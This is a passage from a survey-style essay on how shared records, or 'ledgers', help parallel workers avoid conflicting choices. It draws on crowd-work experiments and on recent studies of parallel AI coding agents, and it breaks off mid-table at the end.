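Some constraints concern how the outputs compare. Four chapters should have a consistent tone, for example, and two researchers should not investigate the same thing. A worker who sees only one chapter can check that it is formal, but not that it is as formal as the others. Someone has to compare the outputs, and *n* branches have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten branches. A parent can reduce this work by dividing the material beforehand. If one researcher covers sources from before 2000 and the other covers later ones, they won't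 read the same source. As with quotas, this excludes some good answers, such as one researcher's account of how a debate developed from 1995 to 2005.

### Trip planners that leave room for each other

*Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called DPPM that faces all of these difficulties. It uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a language model must write a day-by-day itinerary from a traveller's request and reference data. The benchmark has 13 kinds of constraint, from the total budget to the type of room. The main score is the share of itineraries that meet every applicable constraint.

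DPPM gives transport, accommodation, attractions and meals to four separate agents that do not communicate. This split makes some constraints local. For example, the benchmark forbids visiting the same restaurant twice, and the agent that plans all the meals can check this alone. If each day had gone to a different agent, two of them could have picked the same restaurant.

The budget still spans all four agents, and DPPM sets no quotas. Instead, Lu and colleagues add what they call a global constraint instruction to each agent's prompt. The accommodation agent, for example, is told to respect the total budget, spend as little as necessary on accommodation, and leave as much as possible for the rest of the trip. Each agent proposes several plans. A merging agent tries all combinations of these plans, first combining transport with attractions, then adding accommodation and finally meals. Software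 checks the plans against the constraints, both separately and during the merge, and returns any violations to the agents for up to ten rounds of repair.

With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model, 58.9% of DPPM's itineraries passed. The same model passed 2.8% of the time when it wrote the itinerary directly, and 36.7% with LLM-Modulo, a method that uses the same checking software but does not split the task. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1, DPPM reached 87.2%, compared with 17.8% for direct writing. Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

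| Version of DPPM (Qwen2.5-32B) | Itineraries that met every constraint |
|---|---|
| Complete | 58.9% |
| Without the global constraint instruction | 49.4% |
| With only the first proposal from each agent | 46.1% |
| Without checking and repair | 20.0% |

The instruction raised the pass rate by 9.5 percentage points. Without it, the pass rates dropped noticeably for the budget and for the minimum number of nights that some accommodation requires. This is fairly direct evidence that reminding isolated workers of a shared limit helps, even when the reminder doesn't give each worker a number. But an agent that always leaves as much money as possible for the others will tend to choose cheap hotels, even for a traveller who could afford better ones, and the pass rate doesn't measure this.

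The minimum stay also shows that the boundary between local and global constraints can be unclear. Lu and colleagues call it global in their text but list it as local in their appendix. Both labels make sense, because the accommodation agent can check the number of nights in its own plan, but the transport agent plans the route, which determines how many nights the traveller spends in each city.

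DPPM needs merging and repair because "leave room for the others" doesn't guarantee that the parts fit. Four modest proposals can still exceed the budget together, and low spending doesn't ensure that the hotel is in the right city. The merging prompt also warns that an itinerary can't combine flights with driving one's own car. Having several proposals helps because another may fit where the first does not. For example, if each of the four agents offers two plans, there are 2^4 = 16 combinations to try, and with three plans each there are 81. The work grows exponentially, as in cutset conditioning, but here it comes after the branches have finished.

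The large drop without checking and repair should not all be attributed to conflict between branches, because the same module also corrects mistakes an agent makes within its own part, such as choosing a forbidden kind of transport. The experiment did not separate the two effects. Splitting the task helped even without checking and repair, since 20.0% is well above the 2.8% for direct writing.

### Coherence that is hard to write down

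Every constraint in TravelPlanner is explicit enough for software to check, but many ordinary requests contain unstated constraints. For *PARALLELPROMPT*, Kolawole, Santhanam and colleagues (2025) collected more than 37,000 real chatbot requests that a model could apparently split into parallel parts. From each request, they extracted a template for the subtasks, any context the subtasks all need, and either a list of items or a number of outputs. The shared context works much like a ledger under full broadcast.

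They then compared answers that GPT-4 wrote in parallel with answers it wrote in a single run, and had another model judge the quality. The parallel answers kept 92% of the quality on tasks that asked several questions about one text, and 76% on creative writing. In a reading task, the text already contains nearly everything the answers have in common, but a writer invents much of a story's shared content while writing it.

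One request in the collection asked for five scenes in which the same character shows anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The parent can send the character's profile to five workers, and each can follow it, but one may give her a brother while another makes her an only child. Neither detail was in the profile, and no parent would think to settle every such detail in advance. A single worker who writes all five scenes in order can remember the brother and keep the later scenes consistent.

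Each day of a weekly workout plan needs its own exercises, but the days also have to build on one another, and a sensible plan doesn't train the same muscles hard on consecutive days. A parent could put this in the ledger as a timetable, with legs on Monday, arms on Tuesday and so on. That would work, but the parent would already have made most of the interesting decisions. The more the entries have to do to make the parts fit together, the closer the ledger comes to being a draft of the answer.

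Some requests should not be split at all, such as a request to compare each paragraph of a text with the previous one. Kolawole and colleagues checked requests that had passed their automatic tests for dependencies the tests had missed. They found them in 27% of requests for several similar outputs, 19% of questions about a text and 8% of requests to extract names. Claude 3.5 did the extraction, and a more recent model would probably miss fewer. But a parent who overlooks a dependency will not write a ledger entry for it, and the workers who receive the parts are even less likely to notice it.

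To keep isolated workers from producing the same thing in tasks such as writing ten slogans, Kolawole and colleagues asked each one to start with a different letter of the alphabet. A worker can check this without seeing the other slogans, and if all of them comply, no two slogans are identical. However, two workers can still use the same joke, and the assigned letter may rule out a good slogan. The instruction may also account for some of the loss of quality in creative tasks, because the single run did not need it.

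### Choices that the ledger omits

If the parent does not think of a choice, the workers make it separately. They will often agree anyway, because many choices have a usual option. Suppose each worker independently picks the usual one of two options with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* workers agree is

*p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*,

and the chance that they agree on each of *m* unrelated choices is that number to the power *m*. With *p* = 0.8, this gives:

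| Branches | All agree on one choice | All agree on three choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 31% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% |

(Illustration.)

An option that four out of five workers would choose on their own is still worth a ledger entry if several branches depend on it. For five workers to have a 90% chance of all agreeing on three choices, each would have to pick the usual option about 99.3% of the time. Some disagreements are harmless, such as one branch writing "per cent" and another writing "%", which the parent can quickly fix.

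Copies of the same AI model are more likely to agree than if they chose independently, because they have the same training and so tend to share defaults. As a rough illustration, suppose a shared default settles the choice for all five copies in half of all cases, and they otherwise choose independently as before. The chance that they agree on one choice then rises from 33% to 66%, and on three choices from 3.5% to 29%. The true figure depends on the model and on what each copy has read, since copies that consult different official guides may still choose different discount rates.

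Shared defaults also make some errors harder to find. If five copies all assume 7% when the town uses 3%, their figures will be consistent with each other, and a parent who looks only for contradictions between branches will miss the error.

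## Did shared records help people who worked in small pieces?

Shared records helped people follow decisions that someone had already written down, but helped much less when workers did not realise that a choice affected anyone else. The evidence comes from a few experiments with volunteers, students, programmers and paid crowd workers. Most were small, and none compared the same question tree with and without a ledger.

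### Judging an argument one step at a time

In a 2020 experiment by Ought, people worked with almost no shared context. An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a small tree of evidence, in which subclaims supported the claim and short quotes supported each subclaim. Another expert added quotes to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw single steps without the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was given the evidence. A claim passed only if the judges rated every step in its tree as likely enough.

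Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When the judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With both layers of evidence (depth 2), 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false claims passed. Precision (the share of passing claims that were true) was 0.91, and recall (the share of true claims that passed) was 0.42.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The settings determine how to combine several judges' estimates for a step and how high the result must be for the step to pass. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of settings matters a lot. If a step passes when the 25th percentile of its estimates is above 50%, precision falls to 0.60. This is only slightly better than picking claims at random, since about half of them were true.

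Some errors came from quotes whose meaning depended on the rest of the review, which the judge could not see. One false claim, simplified here, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words may reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The opposing expert could reply only with a short quote, and no short quote made it clear that the activists were adults.

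A shared entry saying "The 'kids' are adults in their twenties" could have fixed this mistake. It would state a fact about the text, not a choice like the discount rate, so it would resemble Magentic-One's fact sheet more than a list of conventions. Someone who had read the whole review would have to write it. The experts in this experiment had read it all, but in a larger tree there may be nobody who has read everything.

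Most of the errors had other causes. Ought went through nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed, and counted the reasons:

| Error | Reason | Trees | Could a shared entry have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim passed | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 | Probably not |
| False claim passed | The step was too complex | 8 | No, it would add to the reading |
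| False claim passed | The quotes were ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Yes, by explaining them |
| True claim failed | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Only by summarising much of the review |
| True claim failed | The claim was not clearly true | 5 | Sometimes, by defining a term |
| True claim failed | The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Yes, by defining its terms |

(Selected reasons. A tree can count towards several. The last column is a judgement based on Ought's descriptions.)

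A claim about a film banned in China shows why a ledger entry would seldom help with missing evidence. The claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. It rested on two subclaims, that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. These don't show that the politics pleased the reviewer, though they sound convincing together. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could have spotted this gap from the step in front of them.

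Indirect evidence causes a different problem. One review describes the small indignities that a decent woman suffers, including a stranger spoiling the plot of her new book. The whole paragraph is positive about the film, but no single sentence reveals much about its quality. An entry in a shared record reading "the reviewer likes this film" would have helped the judges, but it would also have nearly given them the answer.

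Ought had earlier tried live question trees in seven one-hour sessions, with 7 to 10 people in each. They mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The participants found that they needed conventions about the work itself, such as whether a worker should use all the time allotted to a subquestion or give back what they can't use well. They collected proposals in a shared document but did not yet follow them consistently, so writing down a convention is evidently not enough if nobody has the authority to mark it as settled.

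### Ten minutes each, then hand over the notes

The relay experiment gave people much more context, since each participant received all the notes and code from the previous workers. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, before handing it to the next. Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four of them in a total of about 47 hours.

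This low success rate is weak evidence about small contexts in general, because some participants could not have solved the problems alone, and 15 of the 40 problems received fewer than five attempts, which is less than 50 minutes of work. The accounts of what went wrong are more informative.

One player sometimes received a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the player's entire ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained job. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could program that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

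Players soon began using square brackets and strikethroughs in their notes to show newcomers what to skip. Ought listed three other habits that seemed to help: tidying the notes for the next player, writing tests for the parts of a problem, and keeping a task list that marked good next steps. These habits make a shared record shorter or easier to use, and a ledger that reaches every branch needs the same kind of upkeep.

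Good notes would not have solved every problem. The longest chain, with 41 players, made substantial progress but never fixed a one-line mistake in the code. The mistake was hard to find because each player had only ten minutes to understand a complicated program. A test that failed on that line would probably have helped more than a longer explanation of the program.

### A question board for twenty programmers

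LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues ran the closest test of a ledger in *Ask the Crowd* (2015). They recruited 20 students and professional programmers to build the logic of a simple spreadsheet over 30 hours. Participants came and went as they liked, for up to four hours each, and worked on "microtasks", each limited to ten minutes and a single function or test. A panel next to the task showed questions and answers about the project. Anyone could ask, answer, vote, reword a question, or mark it as open or closed. Questions that someone had linked to the current function appeared at the top.

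The panel therefore had several fields of a ledger entry. The open or closed label gave a question's status, the links to functions gave its scope, and the discussion recorded the reasons for a decision. But anyone could change an entry, and nobody had to list the shared choices before the work began, which the parent in a question tree would do.

The participants completed 684 microtasks and wrote 20 functions and 62 tests. They posted 26 questions, some about decisions that affected many functions, such as how the spreadsheet should handle insertions and deletions. Other posts stated a convention that the writer wanted everyone to follow. One participant asked for a common definition after reading several discussions of how formulas should be structured. Another found the question while working on a test and later proposed two alternatives, and a third participant commented on them.

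Some of these decisions affected later work. One reviewer reported that a test and a function's description did not follow a recorded decision, and cited the title of the question. Other participants cited decisions when they reported problems with code or tests. A ledger is meant to allow this kind of branch-by-branch check.

Answers were often slow. Other workers answered 25% of the questions within five minutes, 42% within an hour and 85% within ten hours, although the task that prompted a question might have a limit of ten minutes. One reason was that only 2.3 people were active at a time on average. One participant also said that hard microtasks left no time for answering questions. Some workers stopped waiting and decided for themselves, and sometimes they posted the decision as an answer to their own question, where the next worker could find it.

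Choices that nobody asked about caused problems that took more work to fix. For each new function, some workers wrote the code while others wrote the tests, all from the same description. They often interpreted it very differently and usually didn't mention their interpretation on the panel. The conflict appeared only when the tests ran on the finished code, and resolving it often took significant rework.

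In these cases, both groups had received the same text, so giving every branch the same entry is not enough if the entry can be read in different ways. A programmer who thinks the description is clear has no reason to look for a discussion of it or start one.

LaToza and colleagues ran one larger session instead of a controlled experiment to see how a crowd would organise itself, so the study can't show how many conflicts the panel prevented. Some participants found the panel easier to search and less distracting than the group chat in an earlier version of the system, while others thought the chat would have brought faster answers.

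*Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate study in which chat did not prevent the same misunderstandings. Fourteen developers in two groups completed 1,008 microtasks for a drawing program. Test writers and coders again interpreted function descriptions differently, and some of the conflicts emerged only when the tests ran. Workers caught others earlier. One who had to write a test for whether a drawing element was "correctly well-formed" reported that the instruction did not make clear what this meant. The two studies used different programs, participants and schedules, so comparing them can't show whether the question panel worked better than chat.

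### Trip planners who saw the whole plan

A shared record can also list what is still wrong with the combined answer. Zhang, Law and colleagues tested this in *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* (2012) using Mobi, a system in which crowd workers planned day trips together. The workers all edited one itinerary instead of working on separate branches. Each could see the current itinerary, a map and everyone's ideas, and could earn 15 cents by making a small change.

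The traveller's request combined free text with countable constraints, such as exactly one lunch or at least two hours of "cool artsy things". Whenever the itinerary violated a countable constraint, the software added a to-do item, for example that the plan needed one lunch but had none. The workers labelled each activity with the traveller's own categories, so the software didn't have to know what counts as artsy.

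Zhang and colleagues had crowds plan trips to eight US cities twice, once with the to-do items and once without them. Their averages were:

| | With to-do items | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tasks until the plan first met all the traveller's countable constraints | 16.5 | 39.5 |
| Paid tasks until it also fitted the time available | 22.5 | 45.4 |
| Paid tasks needed to satisfy a violated constraint | 5.6 | 10.5 |

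The actual benefit may be larger. Some plans in the group without to-do items never met every constraint, and for those plans Zhang and colleagues used the number of tasks completed by the end of the experiment.

Both groups could read the request and see the whole plan, so the improvement came from drawing workers' attention to the constraints that the plan currently violated, not from giving them access to more information. Workers had to click to open the request, so the to-do items may also have helped by making the constraints harder to overlook.

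A question tree could use the same idea without showing every worker the whole plan. When the four depot branches in the bus example exceeded their shared cap, a program could have added up the proposals and told the workers on each branch that the total was $20m over. The workers would still have needed a rule for dividing the cuts, but they would have known about the problem without reading each other's work. Mobi did not test this arrangement, since its workers could always see the full itinerary.

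In a second study, ten people used Mobi to plan upcoming trips. All thought the itinerary met most or all of their stated requirements. But one complained that there was far too much in a single day, and another had not expected so much travel between uptown and downtown. The workers had followed the requests, which did not mention these preferences.

Zhang and colleagues then entered feedback from two of the travellers as to-do items, one asking the crowd to stay in midtown and the other asking for fewer islands and a less crowded day. Within a few more tasks, workers removed the unwanted activities and rearranged the rest. This was an informal check on two trips, but it suggests that workers can repair a plan with little extra work once someone states the missing constraint. Seven of the ten travellers never went back to edit their request or add notes during planning, so if a system relies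 on travellers to volunteer such constraints, they will often come too late.

### Who notices that a choice is shared?

People in both the spreadsheet and travel experiments acted on shared requirements once these were written where they could see them. Mobi's software automatically detected violations of countable constraints, whereas the programmers had to notice themselves when a choice affected others, and often did not. Recording decisions is useful, but the evidence gives little reason to expect isolated workers to reliably recognise which decisions to record.

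The spreadsheet participants suggested several improvements. One wanted to require people returning to a function to read any new posts about it before starting. That would spread existing decisions, but it would not reveal an ambiguity that nobody had discussed. Four participants wanted a wiki for terms and definitions. This might help with words that workers know are unclear, but workers are unlikely to look up a word they think they understand. Another participant wanted a project manager who could decide disputed questions.

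A manager could also check a function's description before handing it to the coders and testers by asking two people what the function should do with, say, an empty spreadsheet cell. If their answers differed, the manager could settle the matter before anyone wrote code. The parent in a question tree could do the same with a draft ledger entry by asking two workers to apply it to a small case. None of these studies tested such a check, and it would find only the differences that the chosen case exposed.

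Another solution is to stop splitting the work where the conflict arises. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019) describes a system in which one worker chooses a single behaviour of a function, writes a test for it and then writes the code. Both come from the same interpretation, so they should not conflict. But if the worker misunderstands the description, the code may pass a test that is wrong in the same way. To catch this mistake, a reviewer has to compare the work with the description.

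Aghayi and LaToza's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* (2023) compared this system with ordinary programming. Fourteen developers worked alone and another fourteen in two crowds of seven. They had 205 minutes to build part of an online shop with 39 required behaviours. On average, a crowd completed 29.5 behaviours and a lone developer 5.28, but crowd members completed 1.2 behaviours per person-hour, compared with 1.6 for those working alone. Only 54% of the code crowd members submitted was still there at the end, because others had edited or deleted the rest. Reviewers who did not know which group had written the code found no significant difference in quality.

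This is good evidence that many small contributions can produce a working program faster than one person can, though less efficiently. It doesn't show how much a shared record helped, because the crowds had tests, reviews and a ready-made programming environment as well as a question-and-answer feature. The researchers had also written detailed task descriptions for both groups and given the crowds the signature of each function, which specifies what the function takes in. Many of the crowds' shared choices had therefore been made before they started.

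That preparation can take a long time. Aghayi and LaToza mention an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks analysing requirements and preparing the design. Six crowd workers then used this material to build a web application over four weeks. Much of the design work would have been necessary however the project was organised, so the use of small tasks doesn't account for all of the two weeks. But the example gives some idea of how much thought may go into shared instructions, even if each one takes only a few seconds to read.

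## Do shared decisions keep AI agents from conflicting?

AI agents that work in parallel avoid many conflicts if, before they start, they learn exactly what the others have decided. In coding experiments, a short note about a renamed function or an approved module prevented most of the failures that occurred without it. Notes and messages helped much less when two agents had to change the same code. Letting one agent finish before the other began, or putting one in charge of that code, worked better.

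### Decisions that come with every action

In 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued that most people should not build systems of several agents. *Context Engineering* (2025) reproduces his two principles. One is that agents should share their context, including full traces (records of everything an agent has read and done), not just individual messages. The other is that "actions carry implicit decisions", so agents that act separately can make conflicting decisions.

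jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, describes his example of agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A main agent asks one subagent to build the background and another to build the bird. The background may come out looking like Super Mario, and the bird may belong to a different game.

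Sending both subagents the original request would not be enough. According to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, an agent in a real product has usually exchanged several messages with the user, used tools and made decisions before it delegates. All of this affects what a subtask means.

A ledger could list those earlier decisions, but Yan also objected that subagents keep making decisions after the split. Even if each one starts with the main agent's full context, it has no access to the decisions the others make while they work in parallel. He considered it more reliable to run subagents one after another, so that each has access to what the previous one did. The drawback is that the context keeps growing. According to jxnl.co, Cognition trained a special model to compress it.

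Yan softened his position in April 2026, when Cognition (2026) announced his article *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. On its blog, Cognition summarises the new view as accepting a narrower class of systems, in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded". Many agents may read, search and criticise, but only one changes the code. A reviewer fits this rule because it can find faults without editing. ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that Devin's review feature catches an average of two bugs per proposed change, and that 58% of those bugs are severe.

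Cognition's own product seems to apply the rule loosely. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), which Cognition published a month earlier, describes a Devin that divides a large task among several others, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves any conflicts. Several agents can therefore change code at the same time, each in a separate copy, while one remains responsible for the combined result.

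These are a company's accounts of its own product, without controlled comparisons. Several research groups have since measured how often parallel agents conflict and what reduces those conflicts.

### Telling an agent exactly what has changed

Two changes to a program can each work alone but fail when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping copies of the prices in memory, and makes the existing update function delete outdated copies. Another agent, who can't see this work, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. This leaves the outdated copies in memory, so the service keeps returning 100 for an item that now costs 80. Software for merging code accepts both changes because they affect different lines.

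Xia and colleagues measured such conflicts by running the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined. They counted a conflict only if a test passed with each change alone but failed with the two combined.

In one experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote a new function that used an existing function in Django, a web framework, while a script changed the existing function by renaming it, adding a required input or changing the form of its result. The experiment covered 12 functions and three kinds of change, with three attempts at each combination. The combined code had a conflict in 105 of the 108 runs (97%).

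Xia and colleagues then gave the agent a message describing the other change, for example that `phone2numeric` had been renamed `phone_to_numeric`. The combined code worked in 89 of 108 runs, or 82%. When the other change added a required input, the agent sometimes edited the existing function itself, so the two changes affected the same lines and would not merge. Among the runs that merged, 93% worked. A ledger entry that also names who may change the function might have stopped the agent from editing it, though they did not test this.

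In a simpler experiment with four purpose-built functions, a message of about 130 tokens cut the average number of newly failing tests from 2.50 to 0.04.

The researchers generated these messages from a finished change, so they were more complete and correct than agents could expect to send each other while working. A parent in a question tree can give its branches information that good only about choices it makes before they start. For example, the parent can put a function's new name in the ledger if it decides on the rename itself, but if a branch decides to rename the function halfway through, the other branches already have an outdated ledger.

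Vague information does little to keep agents from conflicting. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), one agent replaced an invoice's `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, while another wrote code to add up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program failed in all 15 runs without coordination, and again in all 15 when the second agent received only a warning that a teammate might be editing something relevant. All 15 runs succeeded when a planning program gave the second agent the exact change in advance and merged the first agent's work before the second's. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with the plan.

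The plan differed from the warning in timing, detail and merge order, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. But the detail must have mattered, because the second agent had no other way to learn the name `amountCents` or the change of unit.

Another of Muku's experiments comes closer to testing a single ledger entry. In a small program, either of two modules could handle logins, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. Without a record of the decision, agents chose the wrong module in all ten runs, five with a strong model and five with a small one. When an earlier session had recorded the decision, later agents never made the mistake.

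The agents without the record called the choice a tie and guessed, and they guessed wrong in all ten runs. If each guess had been a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024. The models therefore probably shared a default, so comparing parallel branches would not have exposed the mistake.

### How often is a missing agreement the problem?

The 97% conflict rate comes from tasks that Xia and colleagues designed to produce conflicts. They also tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django. For each pair, AI agents separately carried out two tasks that human developers had already completed, and the researchers merged the results. Only one of 834 runs had a conflict, and it affected one test.

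The rates differ because the researchers obtained the two sets of tasks differently. In the constructed tasks, a script always broke a function that the agent had to call. The real changes had already been through review, and developers may have made them compatible along the way. In one pair, a developer had extended a function's inputs in a way that worked with the other change.

The selection also removed many obvious clashes. Xia and colleagues looked for pairs that edited the same file, but dropped those whose human-written versions would not merge, about 36% of a representative batch. So neither rate is an estimate of how often agents conflict in everyday work. Measuring that would require records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

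An early version of the grading found many more conflicts between the real changes. The researchers had run both tasks' tests on the combined code, but only a task's own tests on each separate change. If a change broke the other task's tests on its own, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like a conflict. Nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared when the researchers ran every test in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

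In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for coordination problems of every kind. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without parallel subagents. The main agent decided when to delegate and what to pass on, much as a parent does in a question tree. The researchers examined all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and found 804 problems in 650 of them.

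| Type of problem | Share of the 804 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 33.2% | One agent overwrites another's file |
| Managing subagents at work | 29.0% | A subagent has to stop before it has finished |
| Dividing up the work | 28.5% | Nobody receives the core module |
| Passing on context | 9.3% | Two subagents have no agreed interface |

A ledger deals most directly with the context problems, the smallest category. In 23 of these problems (2.9% of all problems), a subagent did not receive all its requirements. In only five (0.6%), subagents had to connect their work without an agreed interface, meaning a shared description of what each part takes in and gives back.

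In one of these five cases, Kimi Code was rebuilding a library for working with files. One subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, but the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed inputs that the functions did not accept. The first test run on the combined code produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the code with the tests. A shared list of functions, with their inputs and results, would probably have prevented most of these mismatches.

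Such lists may still be important despite the low share. Li and colleagues counted problems without weighting them by the damage they caused. The main agents were also already writing instructions for their subagents, and some of those instructions probably contained agreements that would otherwise have been missing.

But a project with an agreed interface could still fail in other ways. Kimi Code also had to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, in 40 minutes. It wrote the common code, then gave 20 subagents the shared interface and the seqtk commands each had to implement. It wrongly assumed that the subagents could run for two hours, waited for all of them to finish, and ran out of time. The program was missing some commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

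The most common problems came from agents writing to the same or related files at the same time (26.5%). A ledger entry naming the owner of each file might stop one agent from overwriting another's file, which a convention about data formats would not do.

### When agents can send each other messages

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can work out shared decisions among themselves. They assembled 155 pairs of programming requests and gave each request in a pair to a different agent, as if two developers were using separate agents on the same code.

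In 70 "complementary" pairs, the agents have to agree on an interface. They might fail to do so if, for example, one agent's function returns a list when the other agent's code expects a dictionary. In 85 "contradictory" pairs, both agents have to change the same code. One request might ask for sorting to ignore capitalization, and the other for an option to sort in descending order. Despite the name, a single program can satisfy both requests, but each agent may replace the sorting line with a version that serves only its own.

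| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Parallel, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Parallel, free to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Parallel, told to announce and reconcile changes | 22% | 71% |
| Parallel, with messages and the other's full request | 56% | 83% |
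| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

(Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Messages went through a shared file.)

Parallel agents did much worse than one agent given both requests, even though Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of merging the agents' work and accepted any that succeeded. The gap remained when each parallel agent could debug its code with the tests for its own request. These agents succeeded on 38% of contradictory pairs, compared with 98% for a single agent that had all the tests. A reviewer who checks branches one at a time would have the same limitation.

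Mediratta and colleagues conclude that communication recovers only a small part of the loss, which describes the contradictory pairs better than the complementary ones. They also tested six combinations of freely downloadable models and agent software. On contradictory pairs, these averaged 19% without communication, at best 28% with messages, and 60% with a single agent. On complementary pairs, the average rose from 53% to 66% with messages, closing most of the gap to the single agent's 72%.

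The difference fits how the pairs failed. In 53% of the failures on complementary pairs, the code merged but the halves disagreed on a name, a function's inputs or the form of some data. A parent that foresaw such a disagreement could settle it in one line. On contradictory pairs, the largest group of failures (58%) involved halves that each passed their own tests but did not combine. Agreeing on a name does not solve that problem, because somebody has to write code that does both jobs.

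The agents usually discussed the right subject, and they reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory pairs and 74% of those about complementary ones. Although most agents sent messages before they began editing, recipients read only 21–23% of messages before their own first edit and never read about a third. Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct design, in some cases because each agent left the merging to the other or because small differences, such as the order of imports, caused a conflict.

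A ledger sent with the question avoids the timing problem because the worker has it from the start. Giving each agent the other's full request had a similar advantage and raised success on contradictory pairs to 56%. But a full request is a very long ledger entry, and with ten branches each worker would have to read nine of them.

The study also tested an arrangement closer to a parent with two branches, in which one agent read both requests, delegated each to a subagent and wrote no code itself. With Claude Opus 4.8, this solved 58% of contradictory pairs and 77% of complementary ones, not far below the single agent. The other models' averages dropped more, from 60% to 46% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones. Mediratta and colleagues did not compare different instructions from the parent, so the result can't show how much a good ledger would have helped.

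### Changing the order and division of work

Running the two agents one after the other recovered most of the loss on contradictory pairs, as Yan would have expected, because the second agent could read the finished code instead of relying on a promise about it. This sequential setup used about as many tokens as running the agents in parallel. Giving each agent another turn used many more tokens without a significant benefit.

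Parallel work often fails to save time, even though it should in principle be faster than working in sequence. In the study by Li and colleagues, average running time was higher with subagents in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Parallel subagents were most useful on the largest projects, where all three main agents passed a higher share of tests with them.

Yan's advice to pass on everything the previous agent did fared less well. When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the history of earlier edits as well as the current code, the share of handovers in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work rose from 15% to 30%. Agents with the history often treated their predecessor's edits as failed attempts at their own task, while agents without it sometimes assumed the same code was existing behaviour and extended it. An edit history isn't a full trace, because it doesn't include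 the earlier agent's reasons. A short entry explaining why the code has to stay might work better than either, but this hasn't been tested.

Agents also conflicted less when one of them clearly owned the disputed code. When agents knew each other's requests, 85% of their conversations about contradictory pairs assigned the code to one of them. These runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without an owner. Some of this difference could be because agents agree on an owner more easily when the task is easy. In 15% of conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, which in effect left a single agent doing the work.

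Muku checked whether agents respect such assignments. Five agents were told to leave a teammate's file alone and put their new code elsewhere, and all five complied.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, divided the work so that fewer decisions had to pass between agents. Their system, Co-Coder, builds a program from a written specification. It first produces a blueprint listing every file, the functions and classes in it, the inputs they take, and the other files it uses. This is a detailed ledger of interfaces, and the researchers gave it to the competing methods too. On 18 larger projects, all with the model gpt-5-mini, the results were:

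| Method | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 20.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One parallel agent per file | 23.3% | 64% | 160% |
| Linked files grouped under one agent (Co-Coder) | 34.1% | 48% | 65% |

(Time and cost relative to one agent.)

With the blueprint, using one agent per file worked slightly better than using a single agent but cost much more. Yang and colleagues attribute the extra cost to mismatched data types between files, which led to repeated repairs that mostly failed. So agents can still produce mismatched parts even when they all have the same list of interfaces.

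Co-Coder chooses its groups by estimating the cost of each possible division,

*T* = *W* + *αC*,

where *W* is the time along the longest chain of work that has to happen in order, *C* is the amount of context that has to pass between agents, and *α* sets how heavily that context counts. Suppose four files take ten minutes each. File B builds on A, and D builds on C, and passing on the necessary context costs the equivalent of eight minutes in each case. D also uses one function from B, at a cost of one minute.

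| Division | *W* | *C* | *T* |
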